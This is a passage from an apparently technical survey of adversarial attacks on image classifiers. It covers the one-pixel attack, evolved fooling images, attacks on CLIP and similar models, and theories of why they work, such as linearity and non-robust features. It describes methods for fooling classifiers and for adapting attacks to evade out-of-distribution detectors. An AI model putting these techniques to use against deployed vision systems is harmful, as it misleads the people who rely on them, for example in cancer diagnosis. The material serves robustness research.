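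For photographs that a network gets right, a better estimate of the attack's success rate is therefore about one in three, not two in three. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019), which also counted only correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, reported success rates of 33% on ResNet, a much deeper network, and 59% on LeNet, a small and much older one. Attacks that aim for one particular wrong label usually fail. On the original photographs, they worked at most 6% of the time, although these searches were limited to 300 candidates and 50 generations.

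Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 16.04% of them. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%. The team searched only for changes that lowered the probability of the correct label, and whichever label then ranked highest became the network's answer. The photographs had about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the team did not lengthen the search to match.

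In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and got almost the same result for AlexNet, 15.4%. Differential evolution also fooled VGG-16 on 11.1% of photographs and Inception-v3 on 7.1%. The three rates don't rank the networks fairly, because the researchers allowed 40,000 queries per photograph for AlexNet and 10,000 for the other two.

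Some of these errors are also mild. Roith and colleagues show a photograph that a network labelled "cup" with 27.1% confidence. After they changed two pixels, the network labelled it "consommé" with 37.3% confidence. The change counts as a full success, even though the network's confidence was low from the start and the two labels are easy to confuse.

### Where the 70.97% comes from

Many writers say the attack fools networks on 70.97% of images with 97.47% confidence. Both figures come from the abstract of a version that Su and colleagues posted in November 2017. They are averages over the three CIFAR-10 networks, whose success rates in that version were 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%. The latest version gives averages of 67.97% and 74.03%, and lists Kaggle as the source of the images.

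The stopping rule also changed between the versions. In the November 2017 version, a search continued until the network's confidence in the chosen label passed 99%. The later limit was 90%, which may explain part of the fall in confidence.

A table in a later version of the paper compares the attack with others on Network in Network and VGG16. According to its caption, one pixel is enough for most natural images, but the success rates in the table are 35.20% and 31.40%. The wording is left over from an early version and fitted the 2017 rates of 73.04% and 66.08%.

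### How hard it is to find a vulnerable pixel

Su and colleagues checked whether differential evolution helped by comparing it, on the Kaggle images, with a search that changes a random pixel to a random colour.

| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

Differential evolution did better than random search on all three networks, by 19, 31 and 48 percentage points. Su and colleagues concluded from the random search results that vulnerable pixels are quite common in the first two networks but not in VGG16.

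What the random search shows about how common successful alterations are depends on how many it tried, and the paper is inconsistent about that number. It reports 80,000 evaluations for both methods, but 400 candidates over 100 generations make only about 40,000. The same passage describes the random search as 100 tries per photograph. Changing the labels of half the photographs in the first column would be remarkable with 100 random alterations each, but much less surprising with 80,000, an average of about 78 colours per pixel.

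In the same paper, an attack took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs a single gradient. An exhaustive search restricted to a few colours can take fewer queries than evolution. Setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 255 gives eight colours, and trying all eight at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 8,192 queries. Roith and colleagues make the same calculation for ImageNet and get about 400,000. Such a search would miss any pixel that works only with an intermediate colour.

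Their comparison also shows why evolutionary search suits this problem better than methods that estimate a gradient. One gradient-estimating method fooled AlexNet on only 1.7% of photographs, because a small shift in a pixel's position or colour gives little information about which distant pixel would change the label. A simple search that keeps one candidate and replaces it whenever a random variation does better fooled the network on 5.9%. Half of its successes took 18 queries or fewer, so the network's label is extremely easy to change for a few photographs.

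Some wrong labels were easier to produce than others. Su and colleagues could often make the network label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, but there were exceptions. On the original test set, ships were often labeled as airplanes, while the reverse was rare. The team suggests this may be because photographs of some classes lie closer to the network's decision boundaries than those of others.

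The attack succeeded more often when it was allowed to change more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels fooled the all-convolutional network on 86.53% of photographs, compared with 68.71% for one pixel. Changing five pixels fooled Network in Network on 86.34%. The three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, so they can't be compared directly. In the first version of the paper, which tested one network throughout, the success rate was 73.8% for one pixel, 82.0% for three and 87.3% for five.

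### How one pixel's effect spreads through a network

One might expect a deep network to dilute a single bad pixel until it no longer matters. Vargas and Su tested this on ResNet with what they call propagation maps. They ran the original and the altered photograph through the network and compared the outputs of every filter in every layer. At each position (a, b) in layer i, the map records the largest difference among the layer's filters:

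PMᵢ(a, b) = max over k of [Fᵢ,ₖ(a, b) − F′ᵢ,ₖ(a, b)],

where F is the output of filter k for the original photograph and F′ its output for the altered one. A second kind of map averages the differences instead. If a layer had two filters, whose outputs at some position fell from 0.9 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.4, the first map would record 0.7 and the second 0.4.

In successful attacks, the disturbance began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. In one example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some differences were close in size to the layer's largest output for the original photograph.

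Failed attacks often looked much like successful ones. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where it did not change the label and mapped the disturbance again. In one case the disturbance had almost vanished by the last layer. In another it was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in the correct label fell from 99% to 52%. In a third it spread in a similar way, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The average disturbance was also very similar in size in every layer for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The main difference was that the failed attacks tended to be further from the centre of the photograph.

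The disturbance spreads largely because of how a convolutional network is designed, so the spread cannot by itself explain why an attack works. An attack works if the disturbance raises the score of a wrong label above that of the correct one, and a map of the disturbance's size does not show whether this happens.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took every successful attack from a sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and applied the same colour change to a random pixel and, separately, to one of the original pixel's eight neighbours.

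| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks found by the search | 2,934 | 1,638 |
| Still successful at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Still successful at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

They concluded that the weakness lies in the small regions of the image that a filter covers, not in single pixels. The sharp difference between neighbouring and random pixels supports this. But moving the altered pixel by one position made the attack fail about two times in three, so the exact position still matters a great deal. The researchers also suggested that an altered pixel works by drawing a network's attention away from the object, but they did not test this.

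### An attack on a cancer detector

A small patch of a medical image may decide the result. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked an IBM breast cancer detector. The detector looks for mitosis, or cell division, in microscope images of tumour tissue and gives each 64-by-64-pixel patch a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis). The researchers used only these scores, as an outside attacker would. They selected patches that the detector scored correctly and confidently, above 0.9 for mitosis or below 0.1 for normal tissue.

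Their search started with 200 candidates and, unlike the original attack, used crossover. They report that 91% of attacks on mitosis patches pushed the score below 0.5. That figure excludes 1,594 searches that stopped right after the first round because no candidate had made much difference, although the researchers class these searches as failures. The table shows how the rates change when they are included.

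| | Mitosis made to look normal | Normal made to look like mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that went past the first round | 3,749 | 205 |
| Score crossed 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success among continued searches | 91% | 84% |
| Success among all patches | 64% | 0.2% |

One pixel could thus hide a dividing cell from the detector in most patches, but it could almost never cause a false detection in a normal patch. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the detector associates mitosis with large dark blobs, which a single pixel cannot imitate. Few errors were extreme. The score fell below 0.05 in 895 mitosis patches (17% of the total), and no normal patch scored above 0.95.

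The altered pixels were rarely subtle. The most common colour, used in 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis patches, was pure yellow, which is easy to see against a dark cell when the patch is enlarged. The experiment also measured the labels of individual patches. A whole slide contains a great many patches, so hiding one dividing cell might not change the assessment of a tumour.

### Faster searches and less visible changes

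Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries or make the altered pixels harder to see. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies of attacks on one or a few pixels, and of defences against them. Differential evolution is still the most common method, but several alternatives are cheaper:

- Sparse-RS, short for sparse random search, replaces evolution with random changes to a small set of pixels.
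- OPPSLA automatically writes a short program that guides the search. According to the review, it needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution.
- RISOPA combines evolution with hints from gradients and runs up to 57 times faster, but it needs partial access to the network.

Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking such methods by their published success rates, because the studies used different images, networks and limits.

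*Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* describes an attack whose fitness score also penalises the size of the change, so the search alters more pixels but each of them less. The resulting image can look as good as one from a one-pixel attack, or better, with few or none of the altered pixels noticeable. Several faint changes may be harder for a person to spot than a single altered pixel, even though one pixel is the smallest possible change by count.

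### Whether the pixel survives resizing and compression

The original experiments altered the exact grid of numbers that the network received. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues converted the photographs from JPEG to PNG, a lossless format, and then resized them to 227 by 227 pixels before attacking them. The cancer study also used PNG files. Neither experiment shows what would happen if an attacker altered one pixel of a photograph before the system processed it in the usual way.

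Resizing would probably remove the change in many cases. Suppose a system shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 227 by 227 by averaging. Each new pixel is then the average of about 310 old ones, so changing one old pixel by 200 steps changes the new pixel by less than one step. A system that instead keeps one pixel from each group would preserve the altered pixel in full about once in 310 times and drop it otherwise.

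JPEG compression is less drastic. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Changing one pixel's brightness by 200 levels shifts the strengths of these patterns by about 25 on average. At a medium quality setting, JPEG rounds the strengths of the finest patterns in steps of around 100, which removes much of that part of the change. It rounds the coarser ones in steps of 10 to 20, so some of the change remains as a faint smudge across the block. Whether the smudge would still change the label would need to be tested. Morshed and colleagues cite a JPEG result only for a different attack, the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate fell to 12.5% under heavy compression.

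Deliberate filtering should work even better. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which usually removes a lone bright dot. Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to resist such methods better than other attacks on a few pixels, though they noted that the extra processing takes time. Morshed and colleagues report a 98.6% success rate for one defence that repairs suspicious pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs. But an attacker who can query the whole system, including any resizing, compression or repair, could search directly for a pixel change that survives this processing.

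### What remains unknown about newer networks

The evidence for the one-pixel attack comes almost entirely from older convolutional networks. Even the 2025 experiments by Roith and colleagues used AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, all designed by 2015. Morshed and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2026 and found virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers or on the image-processing part of CLIP. Most of the studies they found used a narrow range of images, often from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They caution that this gap is not evidence that newer networks resist the attack.

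The design of a vision transformer is not enough to establish whether a one-pixel attack would work on it. An altered pixel enters only one patch, but later layers combine information from all the patches, so its effect can still spread. CLIP's poor results against faint changes are not enough either, because, as Vargas and Su point out, a network can be vulnerable to the usual attacks but not to the one-pixel attack, or the other way round.

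## Confident labels for images that show nothing recognisable

The attacks described so far start from a photograph that a person can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues instead searched for any image that a network would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures of the labelled objects, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns, and only a few resembled those objects.

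### Three ways to make a fooling image

Two of the three methods use an evolutionary search, as the one-pixel attack does. The usual approach would be a separate search for each label. Nguyen's team instead used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which searches for all the labels at once. It keeps an archive with one place per label, and each place holds the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that label. The program runs the following loop:

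1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random.
3. Submit the copy to the network and record its confidence in every label.
4. Wherever the copy beats the image that holds a label's place, put the copy there instead.

Suppose the program alters its best "starfish" image, which scores 40%. The altered copy scores only 12% for "starfish" but 9% for "baseball", beating the previous best of 5%. A search for starfish alone would discard the copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it as the new best "baseball" image. Images for related labels therefore often share an ancestor. In one run, similar patterns scored highly for three kinds of lizard.

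The two evolutionary methods differ in how they store an image. One stores the raw pixel values, which for ImageNet means 196,608 numbers that start random. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing each time the image is copied, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The numbers change independently, so the results look like television static.

The other stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that draws the image. It takes a pixel's position, (x, y), and outputs that pixel's colour. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A sine of y repeats a pattern from top to bottom, and a bell curve of x makes the left and right halves mirror each other. Evolution alters the CPPN's connections and adds nodes, so one small change can redraw the whole picture. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable images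 on the website PicBreeder, by choosing the pictures they liked as parents of the next generation.

The third method, gradient ascent, needs the network's weights. It starts from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, then follows the gradient until confidence in the chosen label reaches 99.99%. This is much like the gradient attacks on photographs, but with no limit on how much the image can change.

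### How confident the networks were

On MNIST, both evolutionary methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. The results on AlexNet were more mixed.

| Images given to AlexNet | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels after 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| CPPN images after 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, all | 60.3% |
| Real photographs, correctly labelled | 86.7% |
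| Real photographs, mislabelled | 33.7% |

A typical CPPN image thus got about the same confidence as a correctly labelled photograph, while a typical static image got less than a mislabelled photograph. The search produced static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 labels, though summaries of the paper often give the impression that the network would readily label static as any object.

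The search was also short. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments and calculated that the original settings allowed about 8,000 tries per label for raw pixels and 2,000 for CPPNs. They gave both methods 50,000 tries and added two newer networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 labels.

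| Method and tries per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Raw pixels, 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

AlexNet's figure for static in 2014 was therefore low more because the search was short than because the network was hard to fool. The transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static, but one network of each design is too few to rank the designs.

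SPOOF, the method in the last row, is simpler than evolution. It starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps the change only if confidence in the chosen label rises. The finished images are still almost entirely black, with only 1% to 4% of the image changed. Mean confidence on AlexNet was 75.42%, so the method failed for a minority of labels, which the medians don't show.

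In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues had the most difficulty producing unrecognisable images that the network would confidently label as breeds of dogs and cats. They offered two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because ImageNet has so many photographs of them. Softmax may also be responsible, because a pattern that raises the score of one small spaniel breed tends to raise the scores of the others, and the probability is then split among them.

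### What the patterns have in common with their labels

CPPN images often contain something typical of the label, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Many repeat the same element. When the researchers erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of an object's overall structure, since real photographs seldom repeat an element this way. The test shows that extra copies raise confidence, but it is weaker evidence that the network ignores structure, because the researchers never compared the images with ones that had the same parts in a sensible arrangement. Later experiments tested whether people can guess the labels without being told.

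If the patterns contain features that really distinguish one label from another, other networks should label them the same way. Nguyen's team tested this with CPPN images.

| Networks compared | Same top label from both | At least 99% confidence from both |
|---|---|---|
| Two MNIST networks, same design | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Two ImageNet networks, same design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| GoogLeNet's images given to AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
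| AlexNet's images given to GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |

With 1,000 labels, two networks that chose at random would agree 0.1% of the time. The images' effect must therefore depend on something the networks share, but mostly only the network used in the search labels them with very high confidence.

The team also evolved images against three networks at once, averaging the networks' confidence. After 4,000 generations, 231 labels had reached 90% or more, and the median was 65.2%. Using several networks did not prevent fooling, but this was a fairly mild test because two of the three were close variants of AlexNet.

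### Adding a label for nonsense

Training networks to recognise fooling images did not prevent new ones on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the training set under an eleventh label, "fooling image", and trained a new network. They then evolved images that fooled it, added some of those to the set and repeated the process, training 15 networks in all. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but new images evolved to fool the network still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

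On ImageNet the same remedy seemed to work. The team trained a new network with 9,000 CPPN images under a 1,001st label, about seven times as many images as a normal label has. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its accuracy on real photographs did not fall. But it also gave the new label to 45 of 70 PicBreeder images, which people had bred to be recognisable. The network had learned to spot the style of CPPN drawings, which is easy to tell from photographs, so the training would not help much against images made in another way.

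Gupta and colleagues got weaker protection in 2025. They added a fooling label to each of their three networks and retrained only the final layer, using 10,000 training images per attack. The only large drop was for static on ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. With 150,000 tries instead of 50,000, SPOOF got confidence back above 97% on all three networks. The 2014 experiment trained a whole network, so the two results can't be compared fairly.

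### Why a classifier has no place for "none of these"

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|X), the probability of each label y given an image X. This only requires boundaries between the labels, and those boundaries divide up every possible image, including the vast majority that look like nothing. The region for "lion" may be far larger than the part of it that lion photographs occupy. An image inside the region and far from its boundaries can therefore get very high confidence without being close to any photograph of a lion.

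A generative model learns the joint probability, p(y, X) = p(y|X) · p(X). The extra term, p(X), measures how likely the image is to occur. A pattern might get 99% for "lion" from the first term, but if p(X) were tiny, the user would know to disregard the label. In 2014 no generative model could handle images as large as ImageNet's, so the researchers could not test the idea.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later findings that generative models can also assign high probability to inputs unlike anything they were trained on. When they do, their estimate of p(X) gives no useful warning that the input is unfamiliar.

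Their own paper proves that high confidence far from the training data is built into a common kind of network. A ReLU network, whose non-linear step replaces negative results with zero, divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an image x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point the image stays in the same one for good. From there on, the score for label k is

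f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The leading label's advantage over each of the others then grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into certainty. With two labels and a lead of 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two labels have the same v_k in that region.

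Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these images is high.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, whose pixel values stop at 255 and so cannot grow without limit. They therefore multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 network gave some label 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

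They also tried to remove the problem by changing how the networks were trained. One method added noise images to the training and penalised any confident answer to them. Another, which they call ACET, first used projected gradient descent to alter each noise image to raise the network's confidence, then penalised confident answers to the altered images. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

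| Test images | Normal training | Plain noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ACET nearly eliminated confident labels for noise, even noise designed to produce them, without reducing accuracy. It did not reduce confident labels for ordinary photographs of objects outside the network's list of classes, which are probably the most common unfamiliar images in practical use.

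*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also adds an extra label, this time with a proof. The label, which acts as "none of these", is specially constructed so that its probability overtakes those of all the original labels as the input moves far from the training data. Like Hein's theorem, the proof concerns inputs scaled up without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the extra label will be the most probable one for a fooling image made of valid pixel values.

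### Photographs that dissolve while the label stays

Perturbed images and fooling images look like opposite failures. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, connects them by turning the usual attack around. Instead of a small change that alters the label, the attacker looks for a large change that leaves it alone:

distance(x, x′) > ε and label(x′) = y,

where x is the photograph, x′ the altered image and y the correct label. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label. If the image is still within distance ε of the original, the program pushes it further out. At the largest setting on CIFAR-10, the L2 distance was about 16, more than 90 times the average change in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The photograph dissolves into coloured noise, yet the network still gives the original label with almost 100% confidence. In effect this is a fooling image that started life as a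 photograph.

Borji's main claim is that people do much worse than the network on these images. The human evidence consists of 260 judgements by five people, and only 106 of those judgements concern images altered by the attack. The rest of the evidence comes from proxies for people, mainly other networks. The table compares the five people with one such network, VGG-11. It also shows how both did when random noise of the same L2 size replaced the attack.

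| L2 size of change | People, attack (judgements) | VGG-11, attack | People, random noise | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% (40) | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% (17) | 96.5% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% (19) | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% (19) | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% (12) | 48.5% | 5% | 14.5% |

The attacked network scored 100% at every size, partly because Borji kept only images that still received the original label. People could answer "cannot tell", and at the largest size they did so 83% of the time. Even so, the fall in their score from 85% to 8% is too large to blame on a small sample, so people do stop recognising the object in images that the network still labels as before.

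The proxy is a poor substitute for people. It classified almost half of the most heavily altered images correctly, while people managed one in twelve. It was also much worse than people at recognising images with random noise. Borji relies on VGG-11 to argue that the attack leaves more of the object recognisable than an equal amount of noise does, but the human results do not separate the two conditions. There are no human data for ImageNet, where the evidence is that CLIP recognised 33% of the most altered images, which came from ten classes, while the attacked network recognised all of them.

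In the same recent study, Borji tested methods for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of normal images.

- A detector based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. One based on energy, a measure computed from the raw scores, did no better.
- A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. It measures how far an image's values in a late layer lie from those of the training images, allowing for their normal spread.
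- When the attacker added a small penalty for that distance to the search, the Mahalanobis detector flagged none, and the attack still succeeded every time.

A second detector fitted to different data also failed, so the attacker did not need to know the exact detector. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught at most half of the images even before the attacker adapted. Adversarial training did not prevent this either. A network with 45% robust accuracy against small changes kept its label on every heavily altered image.

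### Fooling models that match images with text

The argument about dividing up the space has to be modified for CLIP, which matches images with texts instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A caption and its photograph usually get a similarity of only about 0.3 out of 1, because CLIP places texts and images in somewhat different parts of its numerical space. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues therefore reasoned that an unnatural image might match many captions better than real photographs do (*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, 2023).

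Gradient descent can produce an unrecognisable image that matches many captions at once, by repeatedly raising the similarity of whichever caption currently matches worst. One such image scored about 0.54 for the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Another, made for 25 ImageNet labels, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs with those labels and 87.3% of the photographs for the other 975 labels. The newer models BLIP and SigLIP had the same weakness.

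Moving CLIP's representations of texts and images closer together reduced the 99.92% figure to 3.2%. But when Freiberger and colleagues made a new image to attack the adjusted model, it outscored 63.2% of photographs, so the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

In the most recent test, *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image and kept any single change that brought it closer to a chosen target. They made one set of images to fool OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. After 50,000 tries per target, they had changed about 440 of the 150,528 colour values, and OpenCLIP ranked the intended label first out of 1,000 for 94.1% of the images. They made a separate set to fool DINOv3, which learned from images without any text. Those images had about 920 changes each, and DINOv3 ranked the intended label first for 85.8% of them. The same number of random changes had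 almost no effect.

These images rarely transfer to other models. Those made for one version of OpenCLIP got the intended label from another version 1.1% of the time, and from DINOv3 0.6% of the time. Mild JPEG compression or slight cropping also stopped many from working. The CPPN patterns of 2014 transferred between networks far more often, so the near-blank images probably depend much more on quirks of a single model.

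### Chat models can decline, but often answer anyway

A chat model that accepts images can say that a picture shows nothing recognisable, which AlexNet could not do. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) reports several models' replies to one image designed to disrupt them. Gemini 3.0 described corrupted static or noise, while GPT-5.1 described a dramatic moment in a soccer match. One image is not enough to show how often models give either kind of reply.

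Larger tests have used blank or missing images, without searching for a pattern that fools the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) replaced the images in 500 sets of questions. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 72.6% of the time when the image was black and 73.6% when it was noise. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) removed the image and added "no image was provided" to the list of possible answers. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap suggests that whether a model answers without an image depends heavily on how developers train it.

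A confident reply to a blank image may also have a different cause from a confident label for a fooling image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the word "mirage" for confident, often correct answers to questions about an image the model never received. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), leading models kept more than half of their accuracy on every benchmark tested when they were not shown the images. The wording of the question was often enough to produce these answers, whereas a fooling image works because of its pixels.

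## Why the attacks work: the competing explanations

Researchers still disagree about why image classifiers are so easy to fool. The four main explanations are that networks may respond too linearly to their inputs, rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, judge objects by shortcuts such as texture, or accept too many images under each label. Most researchers were trying to explain faint changes spread over a whole picture, and few have tested their ideas against the one-pixel attack or fooling images.

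### Small changes that add up

Before December 2014, the usual guess was that deep networks were too non-linear, and that training left small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued instead that the networks were too linear. A linear model's score adds up the effects of thousands of tiny input changes, as the 3,072-input example showed. Deep networks should share this weakness because developers build them largely from near-linear parts, which are easier to train.

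If linearity makes networks vulnerable, a simple linear classifier should fail just as badly. One that confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time was wrong 99% of the time after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) altered the digits. Wrong answers should also occur across broad regions of possible images rather than in small pockets. When Goodfellow's team altered a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in the FGSM direction, the scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range.

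The idea may also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on the same task would end up resembling the same linear classifier. On digits that fooled both a deep network and a linear one, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was instead compared with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only to images close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. FGSM made the RBF network mislabel 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. However, RBF networks handle ordinary variation between images poorly, and the team could not train deep versions well.

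Linearity also accounts for some fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow's team gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit more than 50% confidence. The network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier made errors on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. On CIFAR-10, adding a single gradient step to noise produced a chosen label 75.3% of the time on average, so noise can fool a small network without evolutionary search.

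The one-pixel attack doesn't fit the linear explanation. If every weight is 0.01, changing one pixel's three colour values across their full range moves the score by at most 0.03, which multiplies the odds by about 1.03. Su and colleagues therefore argued that an accumulation of small changes may not be needed to explain why photographs are so sensitive. To match the shift of 0.96 that FGSM gets from the whole image, the pixel would need three weights of about 0.32, or 32 times the average. A real network may well be that sensitive at a few positions, but linearity doesn't explain why it would be. Linearity could still be a cause of the other attacks, since faint changes across an image and a large change to one pixel need not work for the same reason.

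The extra steps in projected gradient descent (PGD) make it a much stronger attack than FGSM in practice. This is a separate difficulty for the linear explanation, because if a network were truly linear, FGSM would already be the best attack within its L∞ budget and further steps would gain nothing.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the attacks exploit real patterns in the photographs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. The network has no built-in preference for a tail or a pair of ears over a faint regularity in the pixel values.

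They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

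Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its usefulness falls to 0.2, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its usefulness falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

A simple example, based on the kind of two-class problem they analyse mathematically, shows why training would favour such features. Let feature A average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and let feature B average +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and B alone classifies almost all of them correctly. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 500. A typical cat then scores 1 + 25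 = 26. Lowering B by 0.1 changes the score to 1 − 25 = −24, so the classifier labels the cat a dog. A classifier that ignored B would be much harder to fool but much less accurate.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training photograph a wrong label, for instance the next one on the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
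3. Use PGD to alter the photograph slightly until the first network also labels it "frog". To a person it still shows a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their wrong labels.
5. Test the new network on normal photographs with their true labels.

A network that learned the features people see in these images would label normal images of dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong, but the new networks did far better.

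| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong label always the next on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The small alterations must therefore contain information about what frogs look like to a network, and this information also helps it recognise real frogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

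This theory also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from them were also most often fooled by images made to attack the original network.

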